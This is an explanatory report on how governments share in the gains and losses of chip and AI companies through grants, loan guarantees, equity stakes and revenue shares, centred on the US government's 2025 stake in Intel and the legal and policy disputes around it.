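# Government equity stakes, loan guarantees and backstops for AI and chip firms

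## Ways a state can share a company's gains and losses

Governments have long subsidised private companies, usually by giving them money without taking a financial interest in how they perform. Some kinds of support link public money to the company's results. A state gains when a company it owns shares in prospers, and it pays when a company fails after the state has promised to repay its lenders. Since 2025 the United States government has made deals of this sort with chipmakers and mining companies, and politicians and executives have discussed extending them to AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general AI models. The Chinese state has invested in AI companies for more than a decade.

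The US government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. For decades before that, it had relied on grants and tax incentives and mostly avoided owning private firms, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. Debt, either new or restructured, appears in half of the deals in the tracker behind the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*, although shares get most of the attention.

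### The instruments

The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, a US government handbook, lists the forms a subsidy can take under World Trade Organization rules: a direct transfer of money (a grant, a loan or a purchase of shares), a potential transfer (a loan guarantee), tax that the government chooses not to collect, and the purchase or supply of goods and services.

A *grant* is money that the company need not repay. If the company succeeds, the state gets only the jobs, output and ordinary taxes it hoped for. If the company fails, the state loses the money it paid. Governments often attach conditions and pay in stages as the work advances, which gives them influence over the project until the last payment but little afterwards. A *tax credit* lets the company subtract part of what it spends, such as the cost of a factory, from its tax bill. The state has no claim on later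 profits and no control beyond the rules on who qualifies. An ordinary credit is worthless to a company that owes no tax, so a firm that never makes a profit may cost the state little. A refundable credit is paid in cash even if the company owes no tax.

With a *loan*, the state provides money that the company contracts to repay, normally with interest. With a *loan guarantee*, a bank or bondholder provides the money and the state contracts to repay that lender if the borrower does not. The U.S. Code's definition includes guarantees that cover only part of the debt, or only the interest. Loans and guarantees expose the state to much the same loss, which is whatever the borrower fails to repay, less anything the state recovers by selling the borrower's assets. The state pays out a loan at the start, but it pays on a guarantee only after a default. In return it earns only interest or a fee,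 however well the company does. The state's control comes from the contract, which may forbid the borrower to sell assets or pay dividends, and that control ends when the borrower has repaid.

Arnab Datta's *Evaluating a new tool*, an essay for the policy institute Employ America, describes the lender's position as "capped upside but complete downside". An *equity stake*, which is a holding of shares in a company, has no cap on its gains. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains that a state with a 10% stake owns a tenth of the company and has a matching claim on its profits and assets. The most the state can lose is what it paid, but shareholders often lose all of that when a company fails, because every lender is repaid before them.

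Shares also usually carry votes, but how much control a government gains depends on whether it uses them. During the Great Depression, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency that recapitalised banks, held votes in thousands of companies and used them to limit executives' pay and replace officers. In the Intel deal, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

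A *warrant* is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If the shares rise above that price, the state can buy them for less than they are worth. If they never do, the state lets the warrant lapse and loses only what it gave in exchange. The state gets no votes until it uses the warrant to buy the shares.

The trade-law list omits two instruments because neither puts money into the company. A *golden share* lets a government veto specified company decisions, regardless of the share's value, but gives it no part in the company's profits or losses. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese firm Nippon Steel buy the company, and it can now block attempts to cut planned investment or relocate jobs. Under a *revenue share*, the company pays the government a fixed part of its sales, and the government owns nothing. Because the payment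 depends on sales, the company owes it even in a year when it loses money, but the payments stop if the company closes. Any control the state has comes from whatever it granted in return. Nvidia and AMD, two American chip designers, agreed to such payments on certain chip sales to China in exchange for permission to make those sales.

In a *purchase commitment*, the state contracts to buy a company's future output, often at a guaranteed minimum price. It receives the goods but overpays whenever the market price falls below the minimum. If the company fails first, the state generally owes nothing for undelivered goods but loses its supplier. As a customer, the state can specify what it wants and refuse goods that fall short.

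A single deal can combine several of these instruments. In July 2025 the Department of Defense committed to buying all the magnets that MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, would make over ten years, with a price floor. It also lent the company money, guaranteed a level of earnings and bought shares. Datta points out that a company with that much support could probably have raised its capital from private investors. Those investors would then have taken the gains while the public bore many of the losses, which he considers a respectable reason for the state to hold some equity.

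### One plant, three kinds of support

Suppose a new company exists only to build and run one $10 billion chip plant. In the good outcome, the plant is worth $20 billion a few years later. In the bad outcome, customers never come, the company closes, and the plant sells for $3 billion. This example leaves out interest, taxes and inflation.

The state might give a $1 billion grant toward a $10 billion project and leave private shareholders to supply the rest. It might instead charge a one-off fee of $0.1 billion to guarantee a $5 billion bank loan, with shareholders supplying the other $5 billion. Or it might pay $1 billion for a 10% stake in a company that has no debt.

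| Support | State pays at the start | Net result if the plant succeeds | Net result if the plant fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of $1 billion | $1 billion | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |
| Guarantee of a $5 billion loan | Nothing (receives $0.1 billion) | +$0.1 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| 10% stake | $1 billion | +$1 billion | −$0.7 billion |

The grant costs the same whatever happens. If the company doubles in value, so does the stake, and if the company fails, the state still gets a tenth of the $3 billion sale. The guarantee is the only instrument that required no public money at the start, but it produces the biggest loss if the company fails. The state pays the bank $5 billion, takes over the bank's claim on the plant, recovers $3 billion, and loses $2 billion less its fee.

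That comparison is a little unfair to the guarantee, which covers $5 billion of private money, while the grant and the stake supply only $1 billion each. Guarantees appeal to governments partly because they can move this much private capital without spending anything at first. Whether the fee is high enough depends on the odds of default, and official estimates can show either a saving or a cost depending on the accounting method. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* shows that year's new federal loans and guarantees saving $15.3 billion under standard budget rules, but costing $51.9 billion after allowing for market risk, which includes the danger that many borrowers default together in a downturn.

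Debt would affect the stake too, because borrowing makes a shareholder's gains and losses larger in proportion to the money invested. If the company had borrowed half the cost of the plant, a 10% stake would have cost the state $0.5 billion. In the bad outcome, the lenders would have taken the entire $3 billion from the sale, leaving the stake worthless. In the good outcome, the stake would have been worth $1.5 billion, three times its price.

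A warrant makes a guarantee less lopsided by giving the state a share of the gains. With the right to buy a tenth of the shares at their starting price, the state would have made about $1 billion on top of the fee if the company succeeded. Its loss in the bad outcome would still have been $1.9 billion. Congress insisted on warrants for this reason when the federal government rescued the carmaker Chrysler in 1980. Chrysler repaid its loans seven years early, and the government made about $300 million on the warrants, according to Datta.

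The table covers only money that passes between the state and the company. A working plant would bring wages, taxes and a domestic supply of chips under any of the three arrangements, and these are usually why a government offers help.

### Backstops, bailouts and implicit guarantees

A *backstop* is an advance promise that public money will cover losses beyond some point. A loan guarantee is one form. A *bailout* is a public rescue of a firm or its creditors once the firm is in trouble, whether or not anyone promised it. An *implicit guarantee* is a belief among lenders that the government would rescue the firm even though no contract requires it to.

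Guarantees and bailouts can overlap. *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (2024), by the MIT finance professor Deborah Lucas, gives the example of a government that saves a failing bank by guaranteeing its debts during a crisis. Lucas counts the payout as a bailout if taxpayers bear the cost, but not if the government collected a fair premium beforehand or has a credible way to recover the full cost from the industry afterwards. By her test, a guarantee sold too cheaply includes a bailout that may go unnoticed until the borrower defaults.

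Implicit guarantees are harder to see because no document records them. Polackova (1998), writing for the World Bank, distinguished liabilities that a government accepts by law or contract from those that rest on a "moral" obligation, meaning public expectations and pressure from interest groups. The standard American example is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, federally chartered, shareholder-owned companies that backed more than $5 trillion of home loans. Their only explicit federal protection was a line of credit at the Treasury, but investors widely assumed that the government would back their debt. In 2008 it did, taking control of both companies.

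In 2006 Lucas and a co-author valued that unwritten guarantee at about $8 billion over ten years. The cost at the time of the rescue was $311 billion. The earlier figure weights a very large loss by its small probability, while the later one starts from a crisis already under way, so the two conflict less than they appear to. Lucas concedes that the losses were at the high end of the range implied by the companies' share prices. While investors believe the government would rescue a firm, the firm borrows more cheaply, and the government, having formally promised nothing, may collect no fee and hold no shares in return.

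### Why AI and chip firms attract public money

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites projections that AI-related investment will pass $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, with close to $600 billion of it in the United States. Much of the money is borrowed. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud-computing companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Some of the lending relies on backstops that the cloud companies themselves provide to the ventures that build their data centres, and these involve no public money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A company must pay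 for a chip plant years before it sells anything, and a young company with no revenue cannot meet interest payments in the meantime. Datta thinks equity suits a company in that position better than a loan.

Governments also argue that the technology decides national power. They have concrete evidence for chips, since Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced ones and CSIS describes Intel as the only company headquartered in the United States that can produce advanced chips. Britain made a similar case for AI in 2026, when it launched a £500 million fund to reduce its dependence on foreign systems. The argument is weaker for any single AI laboratory in the United States, because the country has several strong ones and could lose one without losing the capability.

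### Two questions about financial ties

Does a state's financial tie to a firm make the firm's failure a national loss? And does it weaken safety regulation? Safety regulation here means binding rules to prevent harm from AI systems, not voluntary commitments, export controls or content censorship.

In the chip plant example, the public loses at most $1.9 billion, which a large state can absorb without much trouble. The term "national loss" fits better when a government comes to think that it cannot let the firm fail, because lenders, suppliers or the armed forces depend on it. The state's tie to the firm would then matter mainly because it makes a rescue more likely, and the rescue could cost many times the original stake.

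A government that owns shares in a company may avoid regulations that could lower their value, such as a safety rule that delays a new model. The strength of this incentive probably depends on the instrument. A shareholder loses from anything that reduces expected profits, whereas a lender or guarantor has reason to object only if the rule threatens repayment. A revenue share rewards the state for higher sales, whether or not they are profitable. A golden share gives the state no financial reason to regulate the company leniently.

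Governments tend to buy into firms they already consider vital, so if a government rescues a company it partly owns, or regulates it gently, the stake may have had little influence on the decision. The United States rescued the insurer AIG and the bank Citigroup in the 2008 financial crisis, though it had owned no stake in either beforehand. CSIS reads the Intel stake as an endorsement of the company's importance to the country. Such a purchase then reinforces the government's belief by signalling to investors that the firm is a strategic asset.

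## The United States government's stake in Intel

Intel designs computer processors and makes them in its own factories. For more than two decades it was the world's largest chip manufacturer, but it passed up the chance to supply chips for the iPhone, missed most of the AI boom, and by 2017 had lost first place to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In 2021 Intel decided to make chips designed by other companies as well, which is known as a foundry business. It had to build expensive new plants while its older business shrank, and in 2024 it lost about $19 billion.

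### The grants that came before the shares

The CHIPS Act, which became law in August 2022, provided more than $52 billion in grants and loan guarantees to bring chipmaking back to the United States. Intel won more of that money than any other company. In November 2024 it signed a contract with the Commerce Department for up to $7.865 billion toward plants in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. The department would pay in instalments as Intel reached milestones, such as finishing construction or hitting a production target. It could withhold money or cancel part of the award if Intel missed a project's deadline, and it would take a percentage of any cash a project generated above a set threshold.

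A separate award of about $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies in a protected facility. Intel is its only recipient, and the terms are secret.

Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, reports that by late June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of the factory award and had asked for another $850 million that it had earned but the Commerce Department had not paid. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the company's directors and the department, so his account is hostile, but he takes the figures from Intel's own reports. Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, had told investors in December 2024 that the contract was "ironclad" and that the company was about a third of the way through the milestones. Three months later, President Trump told Congress that the CHIPS Act was "a horrible,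 horrible thing", and Bloomberg reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might withhold promised grants.

By the summer of 2025, the government did not want to pay Intel on the contract's old terms. Intel had also repeatedly delayed the Ohio plant and planned to lay off factory workers in Oregon and Arizona. Lawfare considers it plausible that the company could not have met its commitments, which would have let the government demand money back.

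### What each side gave

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the fullest public account of the new terms. On 22 August 2025 the government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion, all from the two existing awards, and Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares.

When the deal closed on 27 August, Intel received the remaining $5.695 billion of the factory award and issued 274.6 million shares at $20.74 each. The other $3.175 billion is Secure Enclave money, which Intel still has to earn. Intel placed 158.7 million shares in escrow with a third party, which releases one to the government for every $20 the government pays under the programme. If Intel's eligibility runs out with shares still in escrow, the government gets half of them for nothing and Intel cancels the rest. That rule applies whatever the reason for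 the missing payments, even if the government stopped making them.

In return for the shares, the government dropped most of the conditions on Intel's factory award. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing lists the dropped conditions as the milestones, the government's percentage of surplus cash, and the workforce rules beyond those that the law requires. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects. The deal also ended the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion that Intel had received earlier, which Intel's announcement said was done "to create permanency of capital".

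Intel still may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, expand chipmaking in certain foreign countries, or do some kinds of joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities. The Commerce Department can demand repayment if Intel breaks these rules, but it can no longer do so if Intel fails to build the plants.

The US government has no board seat and no special right to information. It agreed to vote for the nominees and proposals the board recommends and to oppose anything the board does not recommend. It may vote freely only where the law requires, where a proposal would breach the agreement or make it hard for Intel to comply, or where a proposal would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The government also agreed not to sell any of its stake for the first year after closing, and since then it has been able to sell only through broad public offerings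 that banks arrange.

The deal influences Intel's strategy mainly through the warrant, which lets the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business before late August 2030. Fortune (2025) reported that four former Intel directors had called for such a separation two weeks before the deal because they thought only a dramatic break could restore the company. The warrant makes a split more expensive for Intel's other shareholders as the share price rises, because they bear the cost of the government's discount. That discount would have been about $1.1 billion at the market price of August 2025 and would be about $10.2 billion at the price on 1 December 2026.

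### What the shares cost and what they are worth

The government acquired 433.3 million Intel shares for $8.87 billion, an average of $20.47 each, which matches the price in Intel's announcement. The shares were worth about $10.7 billion on the market at the time, or roughly $24.70 each, so the government got a discount of around 17%. The Los Angeles Times column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* confuses the two prices, describing $20.47 as the current market price while giving a total of $10.7 billion.

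Intel announced the government's stake as 9.9%, which is 433.3 million new shares divided by the roughly 4.38 billion that existed beforehand. Once all the new shares were issued, they would have made up about 9.0% of the enlarged company. The stake has since fallen to about 8%, counting every escrowed share, because Intel sold about 242 million new shares to investors in August 2026 and the government bought none.

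The government does not own all of those shares yet. It received 274.6 million at the closing, and Kasanmascheff reports in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* that about 24 million more left escrow in the nine months to 26 September 2026. That makes about 299 million, plus any that left escrow in late 2025. The last column below counts only these shares.

| Date and price per share | All 433.3 million shares | Shares the state had received (minimum) |
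|---|---|---|
| August 2025, agreed price ($20.47 on average) | $8.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| August 2025, market price (about $24.70) | $10.7 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 30 June 2026, the peak ($142.35) | $61.7 billion | $40.9 billion |
| 1 December 2026 ($62.54) | $27.1 billion | $18.7 billion |

The government could not have collected the $61.7 billion on 30 June 2026, because about a third of the shares were still in escrow and the ban on selling had two months left. Even now, selling several hundred million shares would probably push the price down.

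Intel has promised to hand over the escrowed shares at $20 each, so the rise in Intel's share price made that promise more costly to its other shareholders. Accounting rules make Intel record the added cost as a loss, even though no cash left the company. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows a $13.6 billion loss on the escrowed shares in the first half of 2026. Largely for this reason, Intel reported a net loss of $11 billion in the second quarter despite an operating profit of $1.8 billion.

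Intel called the deal an $8.9 billion investment, but Trump wrote that "The United States paid nothing for these Shares", in a post that The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* reproduces. Both descriptions refer to the same payments, and which one fits depends on what would have happened to the money without the deal.

The cost of the shares issued at closing depends on how many of its remaining grant milestones Intel would have reached. If Intel would have reached them all, the government would have paid the full grants anyway. The shares then cost it no extra cash, and Trump is nearly right, although the government also gave up its milestones, its clawbacks and its percentage of surplus cash. If Intel would have missed them all, the government paid out billions that it could have kept. At the end of June 2025, Intel had earned $850 million of the unpaid factory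 money and still had to qualify for around $4.8 billion. The cost therefore lies between almost nothing and about $4.8 billion, plus the value of the rights that the government surrendered. Intel's figure of $8.9 billion is too high as a measure of new public money because it includes the $850 million that the government already owed and Secure Enclave payments that it had already promised in exchange for work.

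### The talks of August 2025

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign immediately over his investments in Chinese technology companies. Tan had been in the job for five months. On 11 August he met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury secretary at the White House, and Trump then praised him publicly. Trump later said he had told Tan that the United States should have 10% of Intel, and that Tan had replied that he would consider it. According to the unsealed court filings, Tan did not mention a stake when he reported to his board on 14 August.

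The Commerce Department made its offer by phone on 18 August. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, reports what WIRED found in documents from Paisner's lawsuit. David Shapiro, a lawyer at the department, warned Zinsner against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and told him that Trump expected to announce a deal on those terms that Friday. According to a summary for Intel's directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but said that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. He also advised the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

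When Intel's board met on 20 August, the directors thought the terms were unattractive in their current form and needed negotiation, according to minutes quoted in a letter in *Schiff, Blumenthal & Raskin Demand Answers from Big Law Firm* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). They approved a deal two days later. Paisner alleges that Intel's law firm, Skadden, apparently never gave an opinion on whether the deal was lawful. Skadden had earlier promised $100 million of free legal work for causes that the president supported, which Paisner contends gave it a conflict of interest.

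These documents are fairly good evidence of what Shapiro told Intel, since the company's own staff wrote them months before anyone sued. They are weaker evidence of what he meant. When he said he could not predict the consequences of a refusal, he may have been making a threat or admitting that he did not know what the president would do. Either way, Intel's directors had reason to fear those consequences, because the president had just tried to remove their chief executive and his administration was holding money the company had earned.

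In their motion to dismiss, Intel's lawyers deny that the board simply gave in, arguing that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Immediate release was valuable given the Ohio delays. Intel also contends that the deal is lawful and benefits the company because it "aligns the U.S. government with Intel". The Commerce Department defends the deal as a proper use of the CHIPS Act, and has not publicly answered WIRED's account of Shapiro's call.

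### Does a power to make grants include a power to take shares?

Paisner's suit is a derivative action, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf because its directors will not. He wants the court to cancel the government's shares. He mainly argues that no law lets the Commerce Department acquire stock in a public company, which would make the contract void regardless of what Intel's board thought of it.

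The department relies on a broadly worded law that allows it to enter into contracts, grants "or other transactions, as may be necessary" on terms it considers appropriate. Government lawyers use the phrase "other transactions" for agreements outside the ordinary rules on grants and purchasing. The CHIPS Act does not prohibit the department from asking for shares. According to Lawfare, the department would probably have to treat an equity investment as a form of "other financial assistance", a reading Lawfare calls expansive but not implausible.

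That reading fits this case awkwardly. Although buying shares in a struggling company does assist it, the department had already awarded the assistance, and the shares look more like something it required in return for releasing the money. The act's stated purpose was to encourage investment in American plants, and this deal removed the conditions that tied the money to building them. Lawfare concludes that the deal probably complies with the letter of the law but may violate its spirit.

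Critics also note that in 2018 Congress expressly allowed another agency, the International Development Finance Corporation, to buy minority stakes in companies, so it knows how to grant the power when it wants to. They also cite an amendment that Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed during the 2022 debate over CHIPS funding, which would have required the Commerce Department to take warrants or equity from companies that received grants. The Senate did not adopt it, but that does not prove Congress wanted to prohibit equity stakes, because a senator could oppose making them compulsory without wanting to ban them. The Biden administration decided against taking equity, partly because Congress seemed to have grants and loans in mind and partly because most chipmakers would have turned the money down and kept building in Asia.

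Two broader legal rules might affect the Intel stake. The 1945 Government Corporation Control Act stops agencies from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" unless Congress specifically authorises it, but a passive minority stake probably falls outside that ban. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of vast economic or political significance. A single stake in one chipmaker may not be significant enough for the doctrine to apply. The argument that it applies is stronger if the court considers the policy as a whole, since the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* counts about 30 such deals.

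Paisner also argues that Intel got nothing for its shares because the government was only promising money it already owed. He cites Trump's boast, "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL". This argument looks less convincing. It holds for the $850 million Intel had already earned, but it is weaker for the $4.8 billion that still depended on milestones, and Intel's release from the clawbacks and cash-sharing terms also had value. His complaint about the voting agreement is more interesting. Intel could have issued non-voting shares, but its directors instead obtained a large block of votes that must normally support them, a benefit no other shareholder received.

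Lawfare predicted in 2025 that the government's best protection would be the lack of anyone to sue it, because a company that has agreed to hand over shares is unlikely to challenge the deal. Paisner nevertheless sued on Intel's behalf in Delaware's Court of Chancery on 5 March 2026. Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), a public copy of the federal docket, shows that the case moved to the US District Court in Delaware on 10 April, under Judge Richard Andrews. Intel and the Commerce Department both asked the court to dismiss it on 21 May. Paisner must still persuade the court that asking Intel's board to sue would have been futile. The legality of the stake is undecided, and the court will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

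When it announced the deal, Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable". It also said that the Commerce Department can change the contract on its own to comply with new federal law, and that no other agency has promised to support the deal. Intel warned of business risks too. Foreign governments might apply their subsidy rules to a company partly owned by the U.S. government, and Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States. Other agencies might want to turn their own grants into shares. Potential buyers or partners might avoid a company whose largest shareholder is also the government that makes its laws. Intel still listed the stake among its risks in the summer of 2026.

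### The arguments for the deal and against it

The simplest argument for the deal is that taxpayers got something for their money. They now gain if any part of Intel does well, whereas under the old contract they would have shared in its success only if particular plants earned more than expected. At the price on 1 December 2026, the shares the government had received were worth about $12.5 billion more than the cash it had paid for them. Sanders, who rarely agrees with Trump on economic policy, quickly supported the stake, which resembled his 2022 proposal.

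Another argument for the stake is national security. Fortune (2025) described Trump's aim as reducing American dependence on overseas chips to keep the country's lead over China in AI. Intel matters to that aim because it is the only American maker of advanced chips. TSMC's $165 billion commitment to American chipmaking weakens the argument somewhat, but TSMC is a foreign company. A former Pentagon official, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the legal basis for these stakes is shaky and welcomes the lawsuit, but still believes equity can be useful for protecting supply chains if Congress sets rules for when the government may take it.

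The government could have taken shares in Intel without dropping the milestones. In *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (2025), legal scholar James Fallows Tierney criticizes the deal from the left on these grounds. He argues that the public took on risk without gaining control, since the government became Intel's largest shareholder but promised to vote as management wished. He also cites another law professor, Brian Quinn, on the government's choice of common stock. Preferred stock could have given the government a claim ahead of ordinary shareholders, improving its chance of recovering its money.

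Under the grant contract, the government could have stopped paying if Intel was failing and missed its milestones. Under the new deal, it has already paid $5.7 billion, and in a bankruptcy it would recover money only after every lender had been repaid. The government gave up protection against Intel's failure in exchange for a larger share of any gains. That looks like a good trade with Intel's share price at two and a half times its August 2025 level, though it would have looked like a terrible one if the company had continued to decline.

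Intel's other shareholders own about 9% less of the company than they would have without the new shares. Whether they are worse off depends on how much of the grant money Intel would have received anyway. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told WIRED that the deal was "straight-up coercion" and that companies under such pressure start making decisions to please politicians.

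Shapiro's remark about customers raises a related worry that, if the administration encourages companies to buy from Intel, some may do so to stay on good terms with Washington, even when a competitor makes better chips. The D&O Diary, a publication about directors' legal liability, notes that the government may now be Intel's regulator, funder, defence customer and shareholder at once. A board in that position can find it hard to tell whether a government request is commercial or political.

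### Did the stake rescue Intel?

There is little evidence that the government's stake caused Intel's recovery, although the recovery is the strongest argument for the deal. The $5.7 billion did help. A person familiar with the talks told WIRED that Intel needed the money because its revenue was falling. Intel spent about $10.7 billion on plants and equipment in the first half of 2025, so the government's cash covered a little over three months of spending at that rate. Intel had already expected to receive the money eventually if it met its milestones.

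Intel's shares did not rise sharply when the government bought its stake in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Intel CEO Who Won Over Trump and Musk Now Needs a Breakthrough* (2026) describes them as stagnant for seven months after Tan took over that March. They did jump 30% on 18 September 2025, when Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment, according to Fortune. By May 2026, investors had other reasons for optimism, as demand for Intel's processors had returned and Apple and Tesla were showing interest in its factories.

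Intel's results in the second and third quarters of 2026 are what one would expect from the AI building boom, with or without a government shareholder. Second-quarter revenue was 25% higher than a year earlier. In the third quarter, sales to data centres rose 78% while sales of PC chips fell 5%, according to International Business Times UK's *Intel Hit With Shareholder Lawsuit After 29% Stock Plunge*. Government ownership did not protect Intel's shares from the bad news about PCs. When the company published the third-quarter figures on 29 October, the shares had their biggest one-day fall in decades, and Intel lost about $140 billion in market value.

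The foundry, the government's main reason for caring about Intel, has improved less. Intel (2026) reported foundry revenue of $5.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and $5.5 billion of internal sales that it subtracts from its company-wide total. Most of the foundry's business evidently still came from Intel's own product divisions.

The government's stake may have attracted customers and investors by showing that Intel was unlikely to be abandoned, and Shapiro had suggested that the administration could help with customers. If so, the Nvidia investment and the Apple talks are not really separate from the stake as explanations for the rise. But nobody has produced a document or customer statement showing that the government's shareholding brought them in. Intel also had an attractive product for data centres when the whole industry was short of capacity, which seems enough to explain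 much of the rise.

By August 2026 Intel had raised $23 billion from private investors, far more than the government had given it, by selling new shares at $95 each. The money was partly for AI projects, including the delayed Ohio plant. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) reports that Tan called Lutnick before announcing the sale, and that Lutnick approved. The agreement gives the government no formal say over new share issues, so the call suggests that the government has informal influence beyond the contract.

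Intel's spending on plants and equipment fell from about $10.7 billion in the first half of 2025 to about $7.6 billion in the first half of 2026, which is disappointing if the deal was meant to produce more American factories. These are worldwide totals, and Tan had announced a slowdown in Ohio a month before the deal, so dropping the milestones may not have caused the fall. But without the milestones, the government has no contractual way to object to it.

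## Government influence over chip firms beyond the shares it holds

Intel's chief executive phoned the commerce secretary before the company sold new shares in August 2026, although Intel's contract with the government didn't require the call. A government's "stake" in a company may mean a claim on its profits, votes at its shareholder meetings, or a veto over some of its decisions. It may also mean informal influence, which rests on licences, contracts or threats rather than ownership. A government can have any of these without the others. The US government owns no shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, yet in November 2026 President Trump helped its chief executive get his job back.

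### What the government holds

The federal government has taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. CSIS estimated in February 2026 that the government had committed about $10 billion, most of it to Intel. The typical stake is therefore small, and many of the companies are in critical minerals or nuclear energy rather than chips.

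Most of these holdings mainly give the government a claim on profits. GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes chips for other firms, agreed in 2026 to give the Commerce Department roughly 2% of its shares, too few to have much influence on shareholder votes. In December 2025 the department announced a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for the machines that print advanced chips, in return for equity. The Defense Department agreed to pay $35.6 million for 10% of Trilogy Metals, a mineral exploration company. The Energy Department let Lithium Americas postpone loan payments in exchange for warrants to buy 5% of the company.

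The government's most valuable block of votes is at Intel, where it has promised to vote as the board recommends on most matters.

U.S. Steel is also on Cato's list, although the government's golden share in the company gives it no part of the profits. Trump could have blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on national security grounds, but only until the sale closed. The golden share gave the government a lasting veto over decisions such as cutting promised investment, moving production abroad or moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. The government has gotten results without formally using the veto. In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop supplying steel slabs to its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned the company that the administration would not allow the plant to close.

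A list of the government's holdings does not show its informal influence. A mining company that is 10% owned by the government probably worries less about the government's shareholder votes than about its next federal permit. Some Democrats in Congress have asked for documents on the MP Materials, Lithium Americas and Trilogy deals, and Democrats have complained that no safeguards stop the stakes from influencing permit decisions.

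The administration defends the portfolio mainly on financial grounds. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, argued that taxpayers should benefit when the government supports a business (The Washington Times, 2025). That argument reasonably supports a claim on profits, but it does not justify vetoes or phone calls. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee and now has "a personal stake in the teams". His objection would also apply to informal influence if officials used it to favour particular companies.

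### A cut of restricted sales

The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China because they could help the Chinese military. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales in China of two chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in exchange for export licences. The companies had designed these chips to fit within earlier limits. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China for a 25% charge. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that other American chipmakers could have the same terms.

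The 15% payments had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for considering a licence application. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that officials expected 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it. The payments are hard to regard as voluntary, because the company could not make the sales without a licence. This weakens the argument the government could make that they were neither a tax nor a fee.

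The 25% charge looks legally stronger. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, under a 1962 law that allows tariffs for national security. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, and export rules require chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, so the government can collect the tariff when they arrive. The Constitution does not forbid taxes on imports, but this tariff exempts chips for American data centres, so it looks a lot like an export tax.

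Under either arrangement, the government earns money by granting exceptions to its own restrictions. Suppose Nvidia sells $1 billion of H200 chips to China and half of that is profit. The 25% charge would bring the government $250 million, five times the $50 million of profit that a shareholder with 10% of Nvidia would have a claim on. The government also collects the charge only if it approves sales to China, whereas a shareholder would profit from Nvidia's business everywhere.

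So far this incentive has been weaker in practice than in theory. Nvidia had sold no H200s under the January approval by the time Trump took its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Beijing in May 2026, according to Semafor. Chinese technology companies were increasingly using Chinese-made chips. The administration also had a strategic reason to allow the sales, to keep American technology the standard around the world. Nobody has shown that the prospect of revenue changed a licensing decision. The White House says it has consistently kept the most advanced chips from Chinese shell companies, and the H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chip when Trump approved it.

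### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that its co-founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive and left the board. News organisations had reported that he had had extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that bought Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department was criminally investigating Megaspeed over possible export control violations. Jensen Huang has said that he did not believe she was an intelligence asset and that he gave her no confidential information.

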